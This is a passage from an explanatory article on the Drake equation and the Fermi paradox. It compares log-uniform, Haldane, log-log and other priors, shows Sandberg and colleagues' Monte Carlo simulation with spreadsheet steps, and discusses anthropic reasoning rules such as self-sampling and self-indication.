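Kipping and Lewis also derive Haldane's prior from a model of births and deaths. They picture the galaxy as a fixed number of seats, each a place that a technological species could occupy, such as a planet or a star system. New species appear at a rate b per empty seat and die out at a rate d per occupied seat. If F is the fraction of seats that are occupied, the population is steady when births balance deaths:

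(1 − F) × b = F × d.

Writing r for the ratio b/d and rearranging gives

F = r / (1 + r).

In simulations of 1,000 seats, b was 3 and d was 0.2, so r was 15. The number of occupied seats rose from zero and then fluctuated around 937.5, which is 15/16 of the total. The occupied fraction, F, is about equal to r when r is small, but is close to 1 and barely changes with further increases when r is large.

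Kipping and Lewis then give r a log-uniform prior. To see what this implies for F, turn the equation round:

ln r = ln(F / (1 − F)).

Equal steps in ln r have equal probability, and ln r changes with F at a rate of 1/(F(1 − F)). The density of F is therefore proportional to 1/(F(1 − F)), which is Haldane's prior. If r can lie anywhere from one in a million to a million, F has a 42 percent chance of being below 0.1, a 42 percent chance of being above 0.9, and only a 16 percent chance of being in between.

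The U shape depends on the assumption that r is log-uniform as well as on the births and deaths. If r had a density of 1/(1 + r)² instead, every value of F would be equally likely. Kipping and Lewis show that another prior on r would produce the Jeffreys curve, though they see no clear justification for that prior. Their derivation still requires choosing a prior, but on r instead of F.

### Do SETI optimists need fine-tuning?

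Kipping and Lewis use this model to argue against optimism about SETI. They say F cannot be close to 1 for technological species, because searches have found none and Earth itself had none for most of its history. But a search of 10,000 stars is unlikely to succeed unless F is well above one in 10,000. Optimists therefore need r to be between about one in 10,000 and 1, although it could be almost anything, including extremely small. They call this a fine-tuning problem. They do not extend the argument to simple life, because a galaxy full of microbes would be consistent with everything astronomers have seen so far.

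The corridor spans four powers of ten, and whether that is narrow depends on the lower limit for r. If r lies between 10⁻¹² and 1, the corridor is a third of the range, and few people would call a one in three chance fine-tuning. If r could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the corridor is 4 percent of the range. Kipping and Lewis acknowledge that their whole argument rests on the absence of a lower limit, and they doubt that anything short of a successful detection could supply one. But if r literally has no lower limit, the same argument would count any corridor with a lower end as fine-tuned, even one that ran from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1, because it would be a vanishing share of the range.

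The corridor also concerns whether a particular search succeeds, which is a stronger claim than that another civilization exists. Someone who believes only that the 10¹¹ or so stars of the Milky Way host at least one other civilization needs F to be above about 10⁻¹¹. That covers 92 percent of the range if r goes down to 10⁻¹², and 11 percent if it goes down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Cooper's *Are we alone?*, a Space.com article about the study, puts the optimists' F closer to 0.5, which makes the requirement sound much stricter. An F of one in a million would already mean about 100,000 civilizations.

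In an example from the study, if r is 10⁻³⁰, extending a search from 10,000 stars to every star in the galaxy makes success ten million times as likely, but the chance is still only 10⁻¹⁹. If r is 10⁻¹⁰, searching the whole galaxy should find about ten civilizations. Kipping and Lewis consider the two values equally plausible. Their argument is therefore a version of the (k − 10)/k calculation with k left open, and it supports pessimism only if one already accepts a very large k.

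### A prior on distance

The physicist Max Tegmark put a log-uniform prior on the average distance between civilizations that arise independently. In Sandberg and colleagues' account of his argument, the evidence suggests that there is no other civilization in our galaxy, so this distance is probably more than about 10²¹ metres. The edge of the observable universe is about 10²⁷ metres away. Only six powers of ten lie between these distances, while infinitely many lie beyond the edge, so Tegmark concluded that the nearest civilization is probably too far away for us ever to see.

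The distance between two civilizations affects whether they could ever make contact, but a log-uniform prior on distance is nearly the same as one on q. The number of civilizations in a given volume falls with the cube of the distance between them, so six powers of ten in distance correspond to 18 in q. The missing limit is now at the top of the range, and the result depends on where it is set. If the range ran from 10²¹ to 10³³ metres, the chance of a neighbour within the observable universe would be 50 percent. If it ran from 10²¹ to 10¹²¹ metres, the chance would be 6 percent.

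A commenter on the forum post *Tegmark's talk at Oxford* suggested ending the prior's range of distances at the edge of the observable universe, since the prior already had a cutoff for small distances. That would make a neighbour inside the observable universe certain, so it only replaces the original assumption with the opposite one.

### Lacki's log-log prior

Lacki (2016) objects in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* that a log-uniform prior with a very low lower limit makes it impossible to learn. Physics allows a finite number of arrangements of the observable universe, which suggests a lower limit for q of one in 10 to the power 10¹²². With this limit, the prior probability that aliens exist in the observable universe is about 10⁻¹²². No discovery could overcome such odds, because fraud or hallucination would always be a more likely explanation.

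Lacki imagines a survey of ten billion planets that reports one civilization. He sets the prior's lower limit for the fraction of planets with civilizations at one in 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, and the chance of a faulty report at only one in ten billion. An analyst with a log-uniform prior would still put the probability that civilizations are anywhere near as common as the survey suggests at about 10⁻⁹⁰.

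His alternative starts from the number of conditions a planet must meet before intelligence can arise. If there are n independent conditions and each has a probability of one half, q is 2⁻ⁿ. Ten conditions make q about one in a thousand, and 100 make it about one in 10³⁰. Lacki argues that we don't know n even to the nearest power of ten, so the log-uniform prior belongs on n. Since n is proportional to the logarithm of q, this spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of a logarithm. In practice he spreads it evenly over ln(1 − ln q), which stays finite when q is 1. The chance that at least one of S sites has produced intelligence is then approximately

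ln(1 + ln S) / ln(1 − ln q_min),

where q_min is the lower limit. Lacki counts 4.9×10²⁰ rocky planets in the observable universe, which makes the top of the fraction 3.9. For q_min he takes one divided by the number of possible genome sequences, or about e to the power −4×10⁹, which makes the bottom 22.1. The result is an 18 percent chance that aliens exist in the observable universe. A log-uniform prior with the same lower limit would give about one chance in 80 million.

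The figure falls to 1.4 percent if Lacki takes q_min from the number of possible states of the whole universe, and rises to 47 percent if he uses the possible shapes of a protein and counts as many sites as physics allows. This spread is modest given how far apart the limits are. The weak point is the assumption that there are many conditions with similar odds. If the main obstacle were a single chemical step with a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰, we could infer little about q from the number of conditions.

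The next table shows, for each of these priors, the chance that the expected number of technological species in the galaxy of 10¹⁰ sites is below one. The lower limit for q is 10⁻ᵏ, and under Haldane's prior the upper limit is 1 − 10⁻ᵏ.

| Prior on q | k = 12 | k = 20 | k = 40 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Jeffreys | 6×10⁻⁶ | 6×10⁻⁶ | 6×10⁻⁶ | 6×10⁻⁶ |
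| Log-log | 5% | 17% | 30% | 48% |
| Haldane | 8% | 25% | 38% | 48% |
| Log-uniform | 17% | 50% | 75% | 95% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors don't depend on the lower limit, but only because they give small values of q almost no probability. Haldane's prior gives half the log-uniform figure because it puts half of its probability on values of q above 0.5.

### How to choose

Sandberg and colleagues recommend asking what knowledge each number in the calculation implies. Anyone who sets k at 12 is claiming to know that q is not 10⁻¹³. Under a log-uniform prior, they are also claiming an 83 percent chance, before anyone has searched, that the expected number is above one. If they can't explain how they know this, they should choose a lower limit they can defend.

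Sometimes a mechanism sets the limit. Sandberg and colleagues cap L, the lifetime of a detectable civilization, at ten billion years, because the galaxy is not old enough for a longer lifetime to increase the number of civilizations in it. Anyone can check that reasoning, but the lower limit on q is much harder to set. Authors often base it on the odds of something forming by blind chance. Kipping and Lewis, for example, cite an estimate of 10⁻⁷⁷ for the chance of proteins forming spontaneously from amino acids.

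Such calculations can be wrong by enormous factors. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of protein folding. A protein of moderate size would need far more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to find its working shape by random search. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has produced molecules whose internal forces guide them to the right shape. Nobody knows whether anything comparable guided chemistry before life began. A calculation that assumes pure chance is therefore a reason to let the prior extend to very small values, but it is not evidence that q is that small.

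Every prior affects the result, so Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, prefers to call a prior "diffuse" rather than "uninformative". He imagines a survey that looks for a sign of life on each planet. The sign can come from life or from a confounder, a natural process that produces the same sign, and nobody knows how common either is. Kipping first gives both unknowns a uniform prior. Together, these priors make it nearly certain that the survey will find at least one sign. In 100,000 simulated surveys of 25 planets, only 136 found none, whereas about 3,800 would have found none if every count from 0 to 25 had been equally likely.

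Kipping also calculates how many planets it would take to reach a Bayes factor of ten in favour of life if every one of them showed the sign. He gets 12,366 with uniform priors and 44 trillion with Jeffreys priors, but his approximation drops a constant, and restoring it lowers the second figure to about 400 billion. Both priors are standard choices for someone who claims to have no opinion, yet even with the corrected figure, the Jeffreys priors require tens of millions of times as much data as the uniform ones.

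An analyst can catch some of these problems early by working out what a prior implies about something more familiar than q, such as the result of a small survey. Where no mechanism fixes the lower limit, the analyst should report the answer for several stated limits. Other people can check and dispute a result such as "between 50 and 75 percent, for lower limits between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰" because it includes the assumption behind the numbers, which "50 percent, using a neutral prior" leaves out.

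## Carrying the uncertainty through the calculation

Once every factor in the Drake equation has a prior, the analyst has to combine the priors into a range of values for N. For decades most authors instead multiplied point estimates, using a single number for each factor with no statement of uncertainty. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, calls this "a fairly popular game" and lists results from the 1960s ranging from fewer than 100 civilizations to two million.

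A point estimate does not show how uncertain its author is, as Anders Sandberg told Space.com for Nola Taylor Tillman's *Alien Life May Be Rare in Our Galaxy Today*. A 1 in 100 chance of life evolving could mean exactly 1 in 100, somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, or anywhere between 1 and 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg and colleagues calculate how much this uncertainty affects the chance that the galaxy is empty.

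### Nine uncertain factors

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" introduces its argument with an invented case. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a civilization arises at a star, and the galaxy has 100 billion stars. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely.

Someone using point estimates would set each factor to its average, 0.1. The product is one in a billion, so the galaxy should have 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7×10⁻⁴⁴.

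Sandberg and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity, doing the calculation, and repeating this many times. In each round, they draw nine numbers between 0 and 0.2 and multiply them to simulate one possible galaxy. The average expected number of civilizations is still 100, but 21 percent of the simulated galaxies are empty.

Lowering all nine factors from 0.1 to 0.06 would reduce the expected number from 100 to one. Half of all draws give an expected number below about nine, and only 18 percent give more than 100. The average is high because a few draws produce very crowded galaxies.

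### Why the average misleads

The formula e⁻ᴺ gives the chance of an empty galaxy when N is known. When N is uncertain, that chance is the average of e⁻ᴺ over all the values N might have. Using the average N as a point estimate in the formula gives a smaller number.

Suppose N is equally likely to be 0.1 or 19.9, so its average is 10. Using the average, the chance that the galaxy is empty is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. But if N is 0.1, the chance is 90 percent, and if N is 19.9, it is practically zero. The average of these two chances is 45 percent, about 10,000 times the first answer.

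The general rule is Jensen's inequality. For any curve that bends upwards, as e⁻ᴺ does, the average height of the curve is at least as great as its height at the average point:

average of e⁻ᴺ ≥ e^(−average N).

The two sides are equal only if N is certain. High values of N cannot make up for low ones, because a galaxy with an expected 100 civilizations already has almost no chance of being empty, and raising the expected number to 1,000 barely lowers that chance. Scott Alexander's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) gives a simpler example, in which God flips a coin and makes either ten billion alien civilizations or none. The average is five billion, but the chance of none is one half, so seeing none should not be surprising.

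All this depends on the stars sharing the same unknown factors. If the nine factors were drawn separately for each star, high and low values would average out across the galaxy, and the chance of finding it empty would return to 3.7×10⁻⁴⁴. As with the guesses at L in Drake's lectures, ignorance about an average widens the distribution of N, but variation around that average does not. Prantzos similarly set aside the spread of lifetimes among civilizations because their unknown mean matters more.

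### Resampling the literature

For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues first based their uncertainty on how much published estimates disagreed. They collected the published values for each factor. A program then picked one value at random for each factor, perhaps a star-formation rate from one paper and a lifetime from another, and multiplied them to get a new estimate of N.

After many repetitions, the mean N was 53 million and the median was 100, but 30 percent of the estimates were below one. The low tail of the recombined estimates spans more than 30 orders of magnitude, far beyond the range of the published totals, because a few authors gave very small values for individual factors.

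The team tested whether a few odd papers produced the result by redrawing the set of estimates at random and repeating the calculation, a technique called the bootstrap. The share of results with N below one stayed between 27 and 52 percent. N fell below 10⁻¹⁰, at which point we are probably alone in the observable universe, 10 percent of the time. The bootstrap range for that figure was 0.2 to 20 percent, so it does depend on a handful of papers.

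The published values are guesses, and people who expect to find aliens probably publish more of them. This optimistic bias makes the 30 percent more impressive. The low tail has a different problem, because one of its values comes from Frank Tipler, who inferred it in 1980 from the absence of alien probes. Anyone who starts from a prior that includes his value and then updates on the absence of aliens counts the same evidence twice.

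### Their own distributions

The second method replaces the literature with the authors' own judgment of what scientists know. The table gives the distribution for each factor and a spreadsheet formula that draws a random value from it.

| Column | Quantity | Distribution | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R∗, stars formed per year | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 | `=100^RAND()` |
| B | f_p, fraction with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | `=0.1*10^RAND()` |
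| C | n_e, habitable planets per system | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | `=0.1*10^RAND()` |
| D | λVt, expected origins of life per planet | Lognormal, median 1, standard deviation 50 powers of ten | `=10^(50*NORM.S.INV(RAND()))` |
| E | f_l, fraction with life | 1 − e^(−λVt) | `=IF(D1<0.000001,D1,1-EXP(-D1))` |
| F | f_i, fraction with intelligence | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | `=0.001*1000^RAND()` |
| G | f_c, fraction detectable | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | `=0.01*100^RAND()` |
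| H | L, years detectable | Log-uniform, 100 to 10¹⁰ | `=100*10^(8*RAND())` |

Sandberg and colleagues give life special treatment by modelling abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, as a chance event with rate λ per unit of volume and time. If a planet has a volume V of suitable material for a time t, the expected number of origins is λVt, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λVt). This chance is about λVt when λVt is small and close to one when λVt is large.

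All three parts are uncertain. The time could be as short as ten million years, if life can begin only during a rare geological upheaval, or as long as ten billion. The volume could be a deep ocean or a thin film of liquid near a hot vent, and the chemistry might also need ingredients at concentrations that are rare even there. Together, these make V uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude.

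The rate λ is far more uncertain, because the difficulty of assembling a molecule by chance grows exponentially with its size. Suppose the first molecule that could copy itself was a chain of four kinds of building block in one exact order. A chain of 40 blocks has about 10²⁴ possible orders, and a chain of 200 has about 10¹²⁰, so a fivefold uncertainty in length would make the odds uncertain by 96 orders of magnitude. Real chemistry may improve these odds greatly, as it does for protein folding, but nobody knows by how much.

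Evolution could also stall after life begins. Life on Earth probably went through an early stage in which RNA both stored genetic information and catalyzed most chemical reactions. Life elsewhere that never gets past a similar stage might evolve too slowly to produce anything complex. Sandberg and colleagues include this risk in f_l, so f_l means the fraction of planets that develop life capable of evolving further.

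"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses an uncertainty of 200 orders of magnitude for λVt, the expected number of times life begins on a planet. About 95 percent of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of the middle, so the 200 orders of magnitude span four standard deviations of 50 each. The paper sets the median at one origin per planet, a high rate chosen because it makes the paper's argument harder to support.

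The mean for N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. N is below one in 52 percent of draws and below 10⁻¹⁰ in nearly 38 percent. This distribution is a prior, so it does not account for the failure to detect anyone or the fact that at least one civilization exists.

Point estimates would have hidden all of this. Multiplying the mean of each factor also gives about 27 million. Multiplying the medians gives 2,000, which would still put the chance of an empty galaxy at only e⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Both calculations use a moderate value of f_l (the mean is 0.5 and the median 0.63), although its distribution gives very little probability to moderate values.

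### Repeating it in a spreadsheet

Anyone can run this simulation in a few minutes.

1. Put the eight formulas from the table into cells A1 to H1.
2. In I1, calculate N with `=A1*B1*C1*E1*F1*G1*H1`. This leaves out D1, which has already done its work in E1.
3. In J1, calculate the chance of an empty galaxy with `=EXP(-I1)`.
4. Copy the row down to row 10,000. Each row is one possible state of the galaxy, given what we know.
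5. Find the average of column J. This is the probability that the galaxy is empty.
6. Count how many values in column I are below one, and divide by 10,000. The answer should be close to 52 percent.
7. Change one distribution at a time and see what happens to the result.

The answers to steps 5 and 6 should differ by only about one percentage point, which is why Sandberg and colleagues report the simpler figure. With 10,000 rows, that figure varies by about half a percentage point between runs. The mean of N is much less stable. It can easily be a quarter too high or too low, because a few enormous values account for most of it.

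The invented case is a good first test of the sheet. Multiplying nine columns of `=0.2*RAND()` together and then by 10¹¹ gives N, and e⁻ᴺ should average about 0.21.

The simulation treats the factors as independent. If the analyst thinks two of them rise and fall together, both should be drawn using the same random number. Sandberg and colleagues looked at two possible links between factors, the spread of life from planet to planet and gamma-ray bursts that sterilize whole regions, and found only modest effects.

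### Is the wide spread knowledge?

Most of this result comes from uncertainty about f_l, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises. Sandberg and colleagues fixed every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature, and 41 percent of the time N was still below 1. It was below 10⁻¹⁰ 32 percent of the time. Those optimistic values can keep N at 1 or above only if f_l is at least about 10⁻¹², and the distribution for life arising is so wide that 12 orders of magnitude is only a quarter of a standard deviation.

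The same width leaves only a 2 percent chance that f_l falls between 1 and 99 percent. Otherwise life begins on practically every habitable planet or on practically none, and these two outcomes are about equally likely because the median is one origin per planet. The 52 percent therefore comes mostly from these even odds, with a small contribution from the other factors. Kipping and Lewis reached a similar two-peaked prior by a different method.

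The result depends on where the curve is centred as well as how wide it is. Raising the median rate of abiogenesis by ten orders of magnitude lowers the chance that N is below one from 52 to about 45 percent, which Sandberg and colleagues fairly call a minor effect. But lowering the median by 50 orders of magnitude, a single standard deviation, raises the chance to 84 percent. Another version of their model, which expresses similarly broad ignorance by giving λ, V and t separate log-uniform ranges, also produces about 84 percent, because most of the range for λ lies at rates too low for life to begin.

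The upper half of the curve is hard to take literally. About 16 percent of the probability lies above 10⁵⁰ origins of life per planet, which is roughly the number we would get if every bacterium-sized drop in Earth's oceans produced new life every 20 minutes for ten billion years. Sandberg and colleagues treat the rate at which bacteria divide as an extremely generous upper limit for λ. Cutting off the curve at 10⁵⁰ would raise the chance that N is below one to about 60 percent, so including the higher values makes aliens look more likely.

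The low half is harder to judge. Nobody has shown whether λVt could be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A standard deviation of 50 is a modelling choice, based on a reasonable argument that the true uncertainty is huge. The table shows how the results change with narrower curves, keeping the median and all the other distributions the same.

| Standard deviation of λVt, in powers of ten | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰ |
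|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52% | 39% |
| 22 | 48% | 27% |
| 10 | 41% | 10% |
| 5 | 31% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | under 0.01% |
| Life certain on every habitable planet | 10% | 0% |

The first row is within about a percentage point of the published figures. (The second row nearly matches Baak and Snoek's rerun of the model, which gave 48 and 26 percent, probably because they read the 50 in natural logarithms, where it equals about 22 powers of ten.)

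The galaxy column deserves much more trust than the universe column. An empty galaxy stays plausible under any of these assumptions, even if life begins on every habitable planet, because intelligence may be rare and civilizations may be brief. An empty observable universe is plausible only if the rate of abiogenesis could be extraordinarily low. With a standard deviation of five, which still covers about 20 orders of magnitude, the chance of an empty observable universe falls to 1 percent. Someone who thinks chemists already know enough to rule out the very low rates should reject the 38 percent chance of an empty observable universe but can keep a good part of the 52 percent chance of an empty galaxy.

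The estimate would also change sharply if astronomers found one planet or moon where life had started independently of life on Earth. That discovery would rule out nearly all the draws with a tiny f_l and lower the chance that N is below one from 52 to about 10 percent. The result would be about the same whether the standard deviation had been 50 or 22, since the discovery would remove the low tail either way.

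### Does the paradox dissolve?

Alexander wrote in *SSC Journal Club* that with this reasoning the Fermi paradox is "done, solved, kaput", and that nobody needs exotic theories about why aliens are hiding.

Carrying the uncertainty through the calculation removes the version of the paradox in which an empty sky is extremely unlikely. That version requires near certainty that N is large, which the simulation shows requires near certainty about every factor. Someone who gives the galaxy even a 10 percent chance of being empty has no contradiction to explain. Restoring the paradox would require good evidence for a lower limit on each factor, and the product of those limits would have to be well above one.

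But people who doubted that aliens exist had always said that at least one of the factors might be tiny. We could give Drake's 240,000 civilizations and Hart's empty galaxy a 50 percent chance each, and conclude without any simulation that there is a 50 percent chance we are alone. A distribution that covers both answers doesn't settle a disagreement about whether life is common. Sandberg and colleagues accept this, and say their conclusion is about "our state of knowledge, rather than a new measurement". In *Alien Life May Be Rare in Our Galaxy Today*, Sandberg says the distribution "could make both the optimists and pessimists happy at the same time".

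The result therefore restates a prior, but it is more useful than choosing at random between Drake and Hart. It follows from ranges that other people can inspect, and most of its uncertainty can be traced to a single factor that chemists and astronomers can study. The calculation also exposes a mistake made by many people who call the origin of life deeply uncertain, which is to enter a single moderate number for it and treat the product as what we should expect to observe. The calculation can't show whether any factor is small, or which one, so it wouldn't explain why the galaxy is empty if it is.

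The sky could also be silent in a galaxy that has plenty of civilizations. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, use Monte Carlo simulation to ask how likely we were to have received a signal by now. In their model, each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which a civilization can send and receive signals. It can also fall back to an earlier stage. Contact happens if at least one planet within range was in its Space Age at the right time for its signals to reach Earth during the past 65 years. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the chances for the individual planets, the chance of contact is

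1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

Assuming habitable planets are common, the median chance of contact was below 42 percent across a wide range of settings. It was below 6 percent if planets typically take as long as Earth did, about 4.5 billion years, to reach the Space Age. Spahn and Teufl conclude that we should expect silence if Earth's timeline is typical.

They acknowledge that nobody knows the true settings, so these figures depend on the ranges they chose. For someone who treats those ranges as a prior, the probability of contact is the mean of the simulated chances, not the median, just as the probability of an empty galaxy is the mean of e⁻ᴺ. A median of 42 percent is compatible with a mean anywhere from 21 to 71 percent. Silence would be unremarkable if the mean were 21 percent and mildly surprising if it were 71 percent.

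## Allowing for the fact that we exist

The prior that Sandberg and colleagues built leaves out the fact that one technological species exists. We could only have found ourselves on a planet with observers. This bias, called an observation selection effect, complicates the common argument that our existence is a sign of others because it would be odd for Earth to be the only success among billions of planets. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about how to allow for the effect, and the same data can give a probability of 50 percent or near certainty depending on which rule is used.

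The physicist Brandon Carter gave the classic argument that our existence tells us nothing about how common life is in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). He starts with a farmer who is losing wheat from a barn and thinks mice and rats are equally likely to blame. The farmer sets a trap, and the first animal it catches is a mouse. This would be evidence against rats if the trap could catch them, but it is too small. It would have caught a mouse first under either theory, so the catch doesn't change the odds.

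Life on Earth is like the mouse. Whether life is common or rare, the first inhabited planet that we examine has to be our own. The likelihood of finding life there is 1 under both hypotheses, so the observation has "no discriminating power at all". Finding life on a second planet, chosen without regard to whether it was inhabited, would be real evidence that life is common. (In the same paper Carter argues from the timing of evolution that intelligence is rare, which is a separate argument.)

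People still make the mistake he described. Cowie (2025), in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?*, quotes two British astronauts who infer from the huge number of stars that aliens must exist. Cowie compares Earth to a marble that turns red as soon as it touches the hand drawing it from a bag. Its colour is therefore no evidence of the colour of the marbles left in the bag.

The rules can give very different answers. Suppose a universe has 10¹⁰ sites where a technological species could arise, and we give even odds to two hypotheses. If such species are common, each site has a 10⁻³ chance of producing one, so we expect ten million. If they are rare, the chance is 10⁻¹² and we expect 0.01. For simplicity, we assume that every species has the same number of members. On Carter's argument, our existence is not evidence for either hypothesis, so the probability that such species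 are common stays at 50 percent.

### At least one observer somewhere

Carter's argument takes for granted that somebody will be there to ask the question. If species are rare in the example, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody ever is. The chance that at least one of S sites succeeds, when each has a chance q, is

1 − (1 − q)ˢ.

The probability that at least one intelligent species exists is practically 1 if species are common and about 0.01 if they are rare. Using these as the likelihoods gives a Bayes factor of about 100, which raises the probability that species are common from 50 to 99 percent. Carter allowed for something similar in his barn example, noting that the argument fails if mice are very rare. If the trap would probably have stayed empty, catching a mouse gives the farmer evidence about how common mice are.

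With 10²² sites instead, we expect 10¹⁹ species under one hypothesis and 10¹⁰ under the other. At least one species was practically certain to exist under either hypothesis, so the probability goes back to 50 percent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption leads to the same figures. Under this assumption, we reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in our reference class. Carter takes a similar view in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), where the class is comparable intelligent observers at other places and times. The likelihood of our evidence is then the fraction of observers who share it. If the evidence is only that we are observers, that fraction is 1 in any universe that has observers, whether it has a few or trillions, so the evidence rules out only universes with no observers.

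Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derive this result from a rule they call full indexical conditioning. An imaginary reasoner, Alice, takes all her memories as evidence. She asks how likely it was both that someone with exactly those memories would exist and that this person would be the one selected from all observers. If there are M observers and each has a tiny chance ε of matching Alice in every detail, the probability is

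(Mε) × (1/M) = ε,

as long as M is at least one. The number of observers cancels. Averaging over the values M might have leaves ε times the chance that there is at least one observer. Since ε is the same under both hypotheses, it has no effect on the odds.

Brewer and colleagues also describe the rule as a computer program that simulates a universe, picks one of its beings at random and prints that being's details. If no beings arise, the program reports that there were none. A programmer who sees a being's details learns that the universe was not empty, but not how many beings it held.

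This rule makes the total number of sites important, which nobody knows. Suppose the universe is equally likely to have 10¹⁰ or 10²² sites, whichever hypothesis about q is true. Of the four combinations, only rare species in a small universe would make our existence surprising, so the fact that we exist nearly eliminates that one. The probabilities that species are common and that the universe is large are then each 66 percent. If we already knew that species were rare, our existence would favour the large universe by 100 to 1.

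*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (Baxter, 2026) argues that if life is extremely unlikely in any one history of the universe, its existence is evidence for theories on which many histories are real, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The argument is conditional on life being rare, which is the question here. But it shows that an analyst can account for our existence by assuming more attempts instead of a higher chance of success on each. With an unlimited number of attempts, the at-least-one rule gives the same answer as Carter.

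### Counting every observer

The self-indication assumption treats our existence as evidence for each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives an example in which nearly everyone would reason this way. A researcher recruits you for an experiment that could have any number of subjects from 1 to 20, all equally likely. You were twenty times as likely to be recruited if there are 20 subjects as if there is one, so you should now think 20 subjects twenty times as likely as one, with probabilities of about 9.5 percent for 20 and 0.5 percent for one.

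Self-indication weights each hypothesis by the number of intelligent species we would expect if it were true. In the main example, the expected number is ten million if they are common and 0.01 if they are rare, so the odds become a billion to one in favour of their being common. With 10²² sites, both expected numbers are a trillion times larger, so the odds stay the same.

An obvious objection to the comparison is that the people the researcher might have recruited already existed, whereas there was no pool of unborn people waiting for a universe with room for them.

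Neal gets the same odds without assuming such a pool. Under his rule, full non-indexical conditioning, you take into account everything you remember, but only as the fact that *someone* with those memories exists. If ε is the chance that a given technological species includes such a person, the likelihood is

1 − (1 − qε)ˢ ≈ Sqε.

The approximation holds because ε is so small. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ nerve cells stored a single bit, there would be about 10 to the power 30 billion possible sets of memories. Neal estimates that the observable universe could have held at most 10⁴² observers. Doubling the number of species therefore doubles the likelihood that one of them would produce you.

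Neal's rule also needs no reference class. There are about 10²¹ times as many bacteria as humans on Earth, so self-indication alone would greatly favour the theory that bacteria are intelligent observers. Applying self-sampling as well would cancel this, because most observers would be bacteria if the theory were true. Neal's rule does not favour the theory to begin with, because intelligent bacteria would not make it any more likely that a human with your memories exists.

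The table gives the probability that species are common in the main example.

| Rule | Likelihood of our existence | 10¹⁰ sites | 10²² sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence is uninformative (Carter) | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Self-sampling; full indexical conditioning | Proportional to 1 − (1 − q)ˢ | 99% | 50% |
| Self-indication; full non-indexical conditioning | Proportional to Sq | 99.9999999% | 99.9999999% |

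### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to self-indication is a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Two cosmological theories fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other only ten. A philosopher who accepts self-indication considers the first theory a trillion times more likely without making any further observations. If an experiment seems to refute that theory, the philosopher will blame fraud or faulty equipment, because the chance of either is far greater than one in a trillion.

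The same thing can happen in the main example. If astronomers examined 21,000 sites at random and found nobody, that would just cancel odds of a billion to one that species are common. But if there were one chance in a million that their instrument could not detect anyone, the odds would still be about 1,000 to 1, and examining more sites with the same instrument would never bring them much lower.

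Brewer and colleagues find the same problem in Neal's rule. They start with a log-uniform prior on the chance that life arises at a site. Neal's likelihood is proportional to that chance, which exactly cancels the prior's extra weight on small values and leaves a uniform posterior. Even if Alice had spent her life in a jail cell, she could then conclude from her own existence that the chance is above one in 1,000 with 99.9 percent probability. The lower limit of the prior, which mattered so much before, would hardly matter.

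Neal replies that the objection conflates theories that differ on how densely observers occur with theories that differ on the size of the universe. To address differences in density, he imagines a few intelligent beings made of plasma living in the atmosphere of every star. In the main example, the beings in our Sun would learn nothing about planets from their own existence. But when they discovered people on Earth, they should multiply the odds that species are common by 10⁻³/10⁻¹², which is a billion. Carter permitted this kind of test, in which the planet examined is chosen without regard to whether anyone lives there.

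Once the star-beings have talked to us, we and they have the same information, so Neal thinks we should reach the same conclusion. We do if we use self-indication. Self-sampling can also produce agreement if we and the star-beings count ourselves in the same reference class. But the odds we agree on then depend on how many star-beings there are, which seems irrelevant to how often planets produce people.

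This is a good argument against self-sampling, but one possible reply is that the star-beings could have looked at Earth and found nobody, while we could not. Carter's critics and defenders disagree about whether that difference matters.

Neal also points out that other evidence limits how common observers can be. If the galaxy held ten million species and each had one chance in 100,000 of having made itself known to us by now, the chance of our seeing none would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, which would more than reverse odds of a billion to one. Without some such limit, his rule gives strange results. In one of his examples, you calculate the number of Earth-like planets in the galaxy with Newton's theory of gravity and get 1,000, then use Einstein's and get a billion. Given your prior opinion and the risk of error, the two results are equally likely. Neal's rule would then give odds of a million to one in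 favor of the second result before you had checked the calculation.

Neal offers less support for self-indication when theories disagree about the size of the universe. The physicist Ken Olum suggested lowering the prior probability of each theory in proportion to the size it predicts, which would exactly cancel the effect of self-indication. Neal finds this contrived, but he argues that nobody has a sound basis for a prior on the size of the universe, so the strange result might come from the prior instead of the rule. That leaves Bostrom's original story without a clear answer.

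### Which observers count?

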